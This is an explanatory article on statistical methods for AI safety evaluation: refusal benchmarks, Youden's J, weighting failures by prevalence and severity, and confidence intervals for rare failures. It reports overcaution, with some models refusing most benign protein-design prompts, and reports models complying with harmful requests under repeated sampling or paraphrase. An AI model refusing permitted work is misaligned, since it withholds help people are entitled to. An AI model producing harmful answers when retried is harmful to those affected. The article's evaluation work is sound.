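Harmless prompts can expose a model that refuses everything on a subject, which harder prompts cannot do. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same task for different targets. The benign version concerns a human protein with no safety flags, the borderline version a protein from a pathogen that needs high containment or is a public-health priority, and the "dual-use" version a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

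Each of 19 models answered every prompt five times, and a panel of language models labelled the answers. The strict refusal rate, which counts both open refusals and answers that deflect the request, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts that every model should refuse. Seven models refused all 15 on all five attempts, so this small test could not separate them. On the benign prompts, the same seven models' refusal rates ranged from 3.0% (Grok 4.20) to 91.5% (Kimi K2.6).

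To combine the two kinds of prompt in one number, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a statistic for judging how well a test tells two groups apart:

J = share of harmful prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

Suppose that one model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 benign ones, while another refuses 99 and 60. The first has a J of 0.90 and the second has a J of 0.39, although the second looks safer on harmful prompts alone. A model that refuses everything has a J of 0, and so does one that answers everything or refuses at random. Perfect discrimination gives 1. In the main results, the dual-use prompts serve as the harmful group:

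| Model | All prompts refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 100.0% | 32.3% | 0.677 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100.0% | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 |

Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but had the highest J of the 19 models, because it refused most dual-use prompts and hardly any benign ones. Kimi K2.6 ranked first by refusal rate but had a J near zero, because it refused almost all prompts, whether risky or benign.

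But J also involves a value judgement, because it gives equal weight to one percentage point of missed harmful requests and one point of wrongly refused benign requests. Grok answered 18.3% of the dual-use prompts, while Sonnet 4.6 answered none. If both kinds of request are equally common, Sonnet is the better model for anyone who thinks a missed dual-use request is more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, as many people would. If benign requests are 100 times as common, that threshold rises to 160 times. Developers should publish both rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

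The result also depends on which prompts count as harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922 when the 15 openly harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones. The model recognised obvious danger but rarely refused the dual-use prompts, and gave partial, hedged answers to 64% of them. It is debatable whether this is a failure, because the dual-use prompts are framed as legitimate research. Grok came first and Kimi did badly with either set of prompts.

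J also does not add room at the top of the scale. All four Claude models refused every dual-use prompt, so their J scores differ only because of the benign ones. Two models that miss one harmful request in 1,000 and one in 10,000 would differ in J by only 0.0009 if they refused benign requests at the same rate. Benign prompts can show whether a model with a perfect refusal score also refuses harmless requests, but a tester looking for rare harmful answers still needs other methods. The scores also describe the service as much as the model, since all the Claude refusals on the 15 openly harmful prompts came from a content filter in Anthropic's system.

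OpenAI also reports paired figures, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than its predecessors on unsafe requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. In biology, however, wrongful refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for Astra, while unsafe responses to severe prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, according to OpenAI's system card. Most people would accept that trade, but they would not have learned of it from the overall comparison.

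### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

Benchmarks usually give each category of harm a share of the prompts that has nothing to do with how often people ask about it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate. They propose multiplying each category's failure share by its prevalence in real use:

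calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence.

They applied this to published refusal rates from AIR-Bench, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the calculation gives:

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
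| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

The failure rate for sexual content is about nine times the rate for self-harm, but its expected number of failures is about a thousand times as high. These figures follow the paper's appendix because the main text swaps the refusal rates and results for the first two categories.

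Weighting doesn't change how models rank within a category, but it can reverse their ranking when categories are combined. On AIR-Bench, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of prompts overall and Llama 3 8B refused 70.9%. Yet across the four weighted categories, Opus has about 20,000 expected failures per million queries and Llama about 13,700, because Llama refused more of the sexual prompts and that category outweighs all the others.

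The weighting also makes the result less precise. In a test with 250 prompts in each of these four categories, sexual content would carry 86% of the total weight, and the other 750 prompts would share the remaining 14%. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each prompt, gives about 333. The weighted average would therefore be roughly as precise as an unweighted average from a third of the prompts.

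The larger problem is the prevalence data, since if a category is three times as common as estimated, the expected number of failures triples. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and present their figures to illustrate how much prevalence matters. The formula also assumes that real requests in a category cause failures as often as the benchmark's prompts do, which is unlikely when a tester has chosen the prompts for their difficulty. Multiplying GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.2% failure rate on sexual content by WildChat's prevalence gives 0.31%, more than four times the 0.07% in OpenAI's simulation. The two figures come from different groups of users and use different definitions, so they should not match exactly, but an overestimate is what one would expect from difficult prompts. Finally, the formula counts every non-refusal as a failure, even a harmless answer.

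Weighting by exposure can also turn a safety score into a measure of popularity. In a trial benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers, Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol carried about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5 in conversations about suicide attempts, although both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimate assumed that ChatGPT had about 20 times Claude's share of users, so the GPT model's potential harm per conversation was somewhat lower. Total harm is useful to a public-health agency deciding where to act first, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots needs to know the harm per conversation.

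### Weighting failures by how much harm they do

The same trial benchmark weights its scenarios by severity. Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert the four levels of a clinical scale into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Expected harm is then the weighted sum of the failures.

Suppose two models each produce 100 failures per million requests. All of Model A's failures are at the second-highest level. Model B has 80 at the third-highest level and 20 at the highest. With the experts' weights, A's expected harm is 100 × 0.4 = 40, and B's is 80 × 0.1 + 20 × 1 = 28. A's expected harm is therefore about 40% higher, although both models fail equally often.

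But suppose someone else considers each level ten times as bad as the one below and uses weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A's expected harm is then 10 and B's is 20.8, about twice as much. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong. People can agree on the order of the levels much more easily than on the distances between them, and here which model comes out safer depends on the distances. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those had a principled justification for their levels.

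Measuring failures in money mostly moves the uncertainty into the estimates needed for the conversion, even though money looks like a more objective unit. Yu and colleagues made a rough estimate of the yearly copyright liability of a service that receives 3.65 million queries a year. They multiplied the number of queries by a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo, the share of queries that are relevant (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%) and a typical court award of $31,591. The result is on the order of $10,000. But awards in their data vary so widely that using one two standard deviations below or above the typical award, on a logarithmic scale, changes the estimate to about $150 or about $1.3 million.

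Even the central figure is probably too low as an expected loss. The typical award is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to rare, very large awards. An expected loss requires the ordinary average, which is about 13 times as high if the awards roughly follow a log-normal distribution. Similarly, if a harm's worst cases are far worse than its typical ones, a tester who assigns each category its typical severity will leave out most of the risk.

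Severity weights are still worth using if the tester publishes the failure counts at each severity level and tries several plausible sets of weights. If one model does best under all of them, the dispute about weights doesn't affect the choice. On the Production Benchmarks, for instance, the GPT-5.6 family declined most clearly on gore, which OpenAI limits to gratuitously graphic content, excluding help with violence. Almost any severity scale would rank a failure there well below a failure on sexual content involving minors, where all three GPT-5.6 models scored higher than GPT-5.5.

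## What zero or few observed failures can prove

Whatever prompts and weights a tester chooses, the evidence is a count of failures among the answers collected. For a good model, that count may be zero. Finding no failures lets the tester set an upper limit on the failure rate, based on how many answers were collected, but it doesn't prove that the model never fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows, so a clean result is evidence against large values of p. The usual convention is to reject every value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The upper limit is then the p that solves

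(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.96% | about 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 in a million |

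A model that passed a 10,000-prompt test without a failure could therefore still fail up to 300 times a day in a service that handles a million comparable requests daily.

The rule of three became popular in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, many of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is 12 times the known risk of the standard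 agent. An agent exactly as dangerous as the standard one would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the new agent's record is very weak evidence about which agent is safer.

Treating the limit as an estimate of the failure rate can mislead. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 prompts in each of ten categories. The limit for each category is 0.3%, and so is the average of the ten limits. But the model has passed 10,000 prompts in total, which limits its average failure rate to 0.03%. Averaging the limits gives a figure ten times too high because it combines the worst case for every category. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this compounding of pessimism and warns that comparing risks through the rule of three can also lead to incoherent conclusions. A model with no failures in 300 prompts has a limit of 1%, while one with 10 failures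 in 10,000 has a limit below 0.2%. The difference mostly reflects the sizes of the two tests.

### Intervals for a handful of failures

When a test finds some failures, the tester needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The Clopper–Pearson interval applies the reasoning behind the rule of three in both directions. For 10 failures in 10,000 trials, the upper end is the failure rate at which 10 or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which 10 or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the true rate is uncertain by a factor of nearly four. (Because the interval splits the 5% between its two ends, its upper limit for a clean test is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Statistical software often prints this larger figure.)

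Many benchmark papers give no interval. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 conference articles, published up to 2024, that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Evaluations that give error bars often use the normal approximation, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and the square root is its standard error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation breaks down near 0% and 100%. With no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, so the error bar has no width, which implies certainty that the model never fails. With one, two or three failures in a large test, the bar extends below 0%.

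Bowyer and colleagues also measured how often the approximation goes wrong. They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions, and checked how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. That average includes many success rates near 50%, where the approximation works well, but it does worse when failures are rare. As calculated earlier, a model with a failure rate of 0.1% gets a perfect score on about 37% of 1,000-prompt tests. The error bar then shrinks to a point at 0% and misses the true rate, so across all such tests the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider the approximation adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but for rare failures its accuracy depends on the number of failures, and a test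 with thousands of prompts may produce only one or two.

They recommend either the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal approximation, or a Bayesian interval. They find Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary, although a little extra width does no great harm in a safety claim. For 10,000 trials, the 95% intervals are:

| Method | Upper limit after 0 failures | Interval after 10 failures |
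|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.038% to 0.162% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.037% | 0.048% to 0.184% |
| Wilson | 0.038% | 0.054% to 0.184% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.037% | 0.055% to 0.184% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.025% | 0.051% to 0.177% |

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believed about the failure rate before the test. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b act roughly like the numbers of failures and successes the tester has already seen. After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every failure rate equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Unlike a Clopper–Pearson interval, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true rate with 95% probability,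 if one accepts the prior.

The uniform and Jeffreys priors give almost the same upper limit when there are 10 failures, but when there are none, switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior lowers the limit by about a third. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors that statisticians call noninformative can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. They also object that these priors assign a 50% chance to rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a new contrast agent. The same objection applies to a chatbot that is ready for release.

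They prefer a prior that reflects real knowledge. For the contrast agent, they chose one with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit and lower than the old agent's risk. But this conclusion depends more on the prior than on the data. The prior already implied an 89% chance that the new agent was safer than the old one, and the 167 patients' results raised this to about 96%. A tester who uses such a prior for a safety score should publish it, along with the limit calculated without it.

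### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose Model A fails once in 1,000 answers and Model B once in 10,000. A tester wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. This chance is called the power of the test. By the normal approximation, the number of prompts needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

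The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 10,650 prompts per model, enough to expect about 11 failures from Model A and about one from Model B.

With only one expected failure for Model B, it would be unwise to trust the approximation without checking it. Fisher's exact test asks how often the observed failures would divide so unevenly between two equally safe models, and it needs no normal approximation. With 10,650 prompts per model its power is about 79%, and it reaches 80% at about 10,900, so here the simple formula is good enough for planning. It gives these numbers for other pairs of models:

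| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 0.5% and 0.1% | 2,900 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 10,650 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.001% | 107,000 |

Tests designed to compare capabilities are usually much smaller. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of three percentage points, and suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests. Two models that both score above 99% differ by less than one percentage point.

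Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference prompt by prompt, so that variation in difficulty partly cancels out. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance by a third. The reduction is smaller for Models A and B because Model B fails on so few prompts that the two models can have few failures in common. Even if Model A failed on every prompt that Model B fails, the required number of prompts would drop by only 18%.

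Comparing several models takes more data because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, applies Holm's correction to all the pairs. Five models make ten pairs, so the correction starts by testing the most significant pair at the 0.5% level instead of 5%. The comparison between A and B would need about 18,000 prompts per model to have 80% power at that level. The library can also calculate power by simulation, which is safer when a model may fail only once or twice.

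Measuring a failure rate precisely takes more data still. The estimated rate has variance p(1 − p)/n, and taking the square root and dividing by p gives the exact form of the relative error:

relative error = √[(1 − p)/(np)].

Estimating a failure rate p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100/p answers, or a million if the model fails once in 10,000. A relative error of 50% takes only about 4/p answers, or 40,000 in this example. By contrast, 30,000 answers with no failures are enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

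### Repeated answers and related prompts

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. If a tester collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, the 10,000 answers are independent trials of how the model responds to those prompts. If none is a failure, the mean failure rate on those prompts is below about 0.03%. But the result is much weaker evidence about new prompts, because the tester tried only 100.

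Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. With m answers to each prompt, the variance of the score is larger than it would be for the same number of independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, is the variance of the failure probability across prompts divided by μ(1 − μ), the total variance of a single result, where μ is the mean failure rate over all prompts of that kind. If every prompt has the same failure probability, ρ is 0 and a repeated answer is as informative as an answer to a new prompt. If the model always fails on some prompts and never fails on the others, ρ is 1 and repeated answers to the same prompt add no information.

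With 100 prompts, 100 answers to each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the design effect is 50.5, so the 10,000 answers are worth about 200 independent trials. More answers to the same prompts would hardly help, because the limit is 100/0.5 = 200 trials. One answer to each of 10,000 different prompts would be worth 10,000 trials.

If none of the 10,000 answers to the 100 prompts is a failure, using 200 as the number of trials gives a rough upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate for new prompts. However, ρ can't be estimated from a test with no failures, so a cautious tester can count each prompt as a single trial. This gives a limit of 3%, which is 100 times the limit for the original prompts.

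Related prompts cause the same problem as repeated answers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each question template. When a small language model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of its score was 2.7 percentage points. When it answered 10 variants from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, while the typical correlation within a repository on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 repositories, was about 0.04. Testers therefore have to measure the correlation for their own kind of prompt.

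Earlier results can provide an estimate of the correlation within templates. Qiu estimated it from 15 of the original questions and used the design effect to widen the intervals for the other 85, which brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98%. The method may work less well for safety scores. Qiu's benchmarks had plenty of failures to estimate a correlation from, and the correlation for rare failures could be quite different.

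Translation also produces related prompts. MGSM, another mathematics test, has 250 questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that accounting for the connection between translations made the standard error 1.9 times as large, so the 2,500 questions are worth about 700 independent ones. A safety test has the same structure if it translates each harmful request into several languages or puts it into many jailbreak templates.

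### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

Engineers faced an extreme version of this problem when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a good estimate. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing a program only by giving it inputs and checking its outputs cannot establish reliability at this level.

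Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Starting from a prior that represents complete ignorance, they showed that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours without failing with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program with 1,000 clean hours therefore has a 50% chance of running for the next 1,000 without a failure. By the same formula, a model with 10,000 clean answers has about a 1% chance of answering the next million comparable requests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini argued that an assessor can be confident of a failure-free run much longer than the test only if they had strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

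Language models are faster to test than flight software because many copies can answer prompts at the same time, and each answer takes far less time than a ten-hour flight. At $10 per million tokens, three million answers of 500 tokens each would cost $15,000, plus the cost of judging them. That would be enough to support a claim of one failure in a million. A claim of one in a billion would cost a thousand times as much. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. They calculated that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target.

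In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about whether the test correctly recognised failures then became more important. For language models, those are doubts about the judge, which a later section covers. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence the assessor has the resources to collect.

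A developer who retrains a model after finding a failure can't simply count clean answers from before the retraining towards the new model's total. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in their original paper that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the direct way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without failures.

One reply to the pessimists is to carefully use evidence from outside the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) acknowledges that when there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and that assessors can seldom justify a complete one. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial prior, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. The method then finds the least favourable complete prior that fits the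 partial one.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident before the test that a model fails at most once in a million answers, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. The least favourable prior gives an 80% chance to a rate of exactly one in a million and 20% to a rate just above one in 10,000. About 15,700 clean answers are enough, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three. With 90% initial confidence, about 7,500 are enough. But if the assessor is initially 80% confident only that the rate is below one in 10,000, the least favourable prior puts the two rates next to each other on either side of that value. Clean answers can't distinguish them, so no amount of testing will raise the assessor's guaranteed confidence.

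Prior evidence therefore helps only if it supports a stronger claim than the one the assessor wants to establish, and that stronger claim needs its own justification. A developer's record offers some support, but it is limited. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a developer's previous eight products all met a target, an assessor who started with no knowledge of the developer's success rate should give the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it. Even this calculation assumes the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a model trained in a new way.

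Another reply to Butler and Finelli is that their test times assume the tester simply waits for failures to appear. A tester who can see the probability of every token from a language model can use more efficient estimators, such as importance sampling, which later sections describe. However, the tester can check the assumptions behind these methods only at failure rates high enough to measure directly.

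An untested assumption of independence can make joint failures look far rarer than they are. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Similarly, if a model and its content filter each miss one harmful request in 1,000, both will miss the same request only once in a million if their failures are independent, but a request disguised well enough to get past the model may well get past the filter too.

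## Sampling the same prompt many times

A test with one answer per prompt can estimate how often a model fails, but it can't show whether the failures come from a few bad prompts or from a small risk on every prompt. To find out, the tester has to give the model the same prompts again, which leaves less money for testing new ones.

### Two models with the same average

Take again the two models with the same mean failure rate of 0.1% on 1,000 prompts: Model A, with a 0.1% risk on every prompt, and Model B, which always fails on one prompt and never on the others. A prompt with failure probability p produces at least one failure in k answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so the expected share of prompts with a failure grows for Model A and stays put for Model B:

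| Answers per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

With 1,000 answers to each prompt, each model fails about 1,000 times in a million answers. Model A's failures are spread across about 632 prompts, while all of Model B's are on one prompt.

Model A is more dangerous wherever someone can retry, such as a user who keeps pressing "regenerate" or an automated agent that tries again after every refusal. Limiting repeated attempts would help a lot, because an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average to succeed.

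Such a limit does not help with Model B's bad prompt, which causes a failure on the first try. A company that happens to build this prompt into a product as a fixed instruction will get a failure on every call. The developer can block the prompt once someone reports it, although a slightly different wording may still cause the failure. If a general chatbot's users send all 1,000 prompts about equally often and rarely retry, the two models cause the same number of failures, and the mean is enough to compare them.

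### What one answer per prompt already measures

It is tempting to think that a single answer per prompt underestimates the failure rate. It doesn't, as long as the tester uses the same decoding settings as the deployed service. The estimate is already right on average, and extra answers only make it more precise. For n prompts with k answers each, the decomposition that Miller uses gives

Var(estimated rate) = (V_between + V_within / k) / n.

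V_between is the variance of the failure probabilities across prompts, and V_within is the average variance of a single answer around its prompt's failure probability. Repeated answers shrink only the second term. Model A has no variance between prompts, so going from one to 1,000 answers per prompt cuts the standard error from 0.1 percentage points to 0.003. All of Model B's variance is between prompts, so however often the tester repeats them, the estimate of its failure rate on new prompts of the same kind keeps a standard error of 0.1 points, as large as the rate itself.

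If the tester cares only about the prompts on the list, V_between drops out. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, a 2026 framework for AI evaluation from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on a broader population of similar ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a driving test with public questions as an example of a fixed set. Another would be a product that sends a model the same 40 instructions all day, but most safety tests are supposed to represent requests that nobody has written yet.

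For those tests, new prompts reduce the variance more than repeats do, if new prompts are free. With a budget of T answers, n equals T/k, and the variance becomes (k·V_between + V_within)/T, which is smallest at k = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same formula for a different statistic and reaches the same conclusion. In Miller's example of a test with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, but asking twice as many questions once each would reduce it by half.

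### Ten thousand answers to each harmful request

Repeated sampling is more useful for finding which prompts can fail at all. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. For each request, they collected one greedy answer and then 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A fine-tuned judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

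| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models gave harmful greedy answers to only five, five, three and one requests, too few to tell them apart. Repeated sampling separated them clearly. Llama-3.1-8B could fail on almost three times as many requests as Phi-4, although their greedy results differed by only two. This is good evidence that, at least among small open models, those with similar headline scores can differ in their rare failures.

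The right-hand column is easy to misread because it counts every prompt with at least one failure. That count can only rise with more answers, and it treats a prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers like one that fails every time. If each of the roughly 230 requests on which Llama-3.1-8B failed only under repeated sampling did so once in 1,000 answers, together they would add just 0.07 percentage points to its mean failure rate. The column is also very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark as failures about 63% of the prompts that the model always answered safely.

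Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after 1,000 answers per request. This can happen if Qwen has more requests with fairly high failure probabilities, which show up early, and Llama has more with very low ones. Which model is safer depends on how many times each request is repeated. The share of requests with a failure after one answer estimates the mean failure rate, so if Llama's share was already lower at that point, it is the safer model for ordinary traffic. Qwen is safer against someone prepared to ask thousands of times.

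The table also has a confound, because its two columns differ in decoding as well as in the number of answers. Greedy decoding can change an average by itself. In one of Miller's examples, a model's expected score on true-or-false questions rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops from 1 to 0. The proper baseline would have been one answer per request at a temperature of 1. Angell and colleagues plotted the count against the number of answers at that temperature, and it rose steadily for every model, so repetition clearly matters. The change in decoding probably explains little of the jump, because Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models of similar size at several temperatures and found that they complied with harmful requests least often at a temperature of 1.

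Even 10,000 answers to one wording can miss failures that a slightly different wording would reveal. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to break the models' defences. They estimated the failure probabilities by importance sampling, which the next section explains. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's failure probability was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the worst paraphrase. The worst of 25 paraphrases is bound to be an extreme case, but a few answers to each would have exposed a problem that 10,000 answers to the original would almost certainly have missed.

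### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Electronics engineers expose components to heat, high voltage and vibration to make them fail sooner. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adapts the idea to language models by repeating prompts at several temperatures. The experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, with 90 prompts from AIR-Bench, five in each of 18 risk categories. A "shallow" test collected three answers per prompt at temperature 0. The deep test collected 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. (Broadwater's shorter paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, describes the same design but gives the number of prompts as about 225.)

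The four models already scored differently in the shallow test, although Broadwater concludes that models which look alike in such a test can fail at very different rates under repetition. Their shallow scores ran from 0.77 to 0.99, a gap of nearly five standard errors even if each of the 90 prompts counts as a single trial. In the shorter paper, three models failed on about 7% to 11% of the shallow answers and the fourth failed on 31.9%, so the weakest model could be identified without 100 answers per prompt.

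The claim has a better chance with Gemma and GPT-OSS, whose shallow scores were close:

| | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow score, 3 answers per prompt | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Score implied by the labels of 100 answers per prompt | 0.876 | 0.924 |
| Failure rate, 100 answers per prompt | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Broadwater's papers do not contain the middle row, but it can be calculated from the published labels. The scoring scheme gives 1 point for a safe answer, 0.5 for one that hedges without refusing, and 0 for a harmful or incoherent one. In the deep test, 80.5% of Gemma's answers were safe and 14.1% hedged, so its score is 0.805 + 0.5 × 0.141 = 0.876. The shallow test used the same prompts at the same temperature, so it should have given about the same score. With three answers per prompt, the standard error due to chance is at most 0.017, but the two tests' scores differ by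 0.102 for Gemma and 0.065 for GPT-OSS.

Depth alone can't explain differences of that size. The shorter paper notes that it computes shallow scores per prompt but failure rates per answer, which may be part of the reason. The two models probably differ in safety, since their failure rates in the deep test are about 2.3 standard errors apart even when each prompt is counted once. (The ratio between those rates ranges from 2.5 to 11.4, depending on whether hedged and incoherent answers count as failures.) But the experiment doesn't show that sampling only three answers per prompt hid the difference. The models' failure rates of 8% and 20% are also much higher than that of a model near the ceiling, which rarely fails.

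Collecting more answers per prompt can raise the share of prompts with at least one failure, but it doesn't change the model's expected failure rate. The two measures are easy to confuse. According to the shorter paper, failure probabilities rose as the number of answers per prompt grew, so tests with few answers underestimate risk. The longer paper gives a more careful account, in which the average failure probability over prompts is already above zero with one answer each and settles as more answers are collected.

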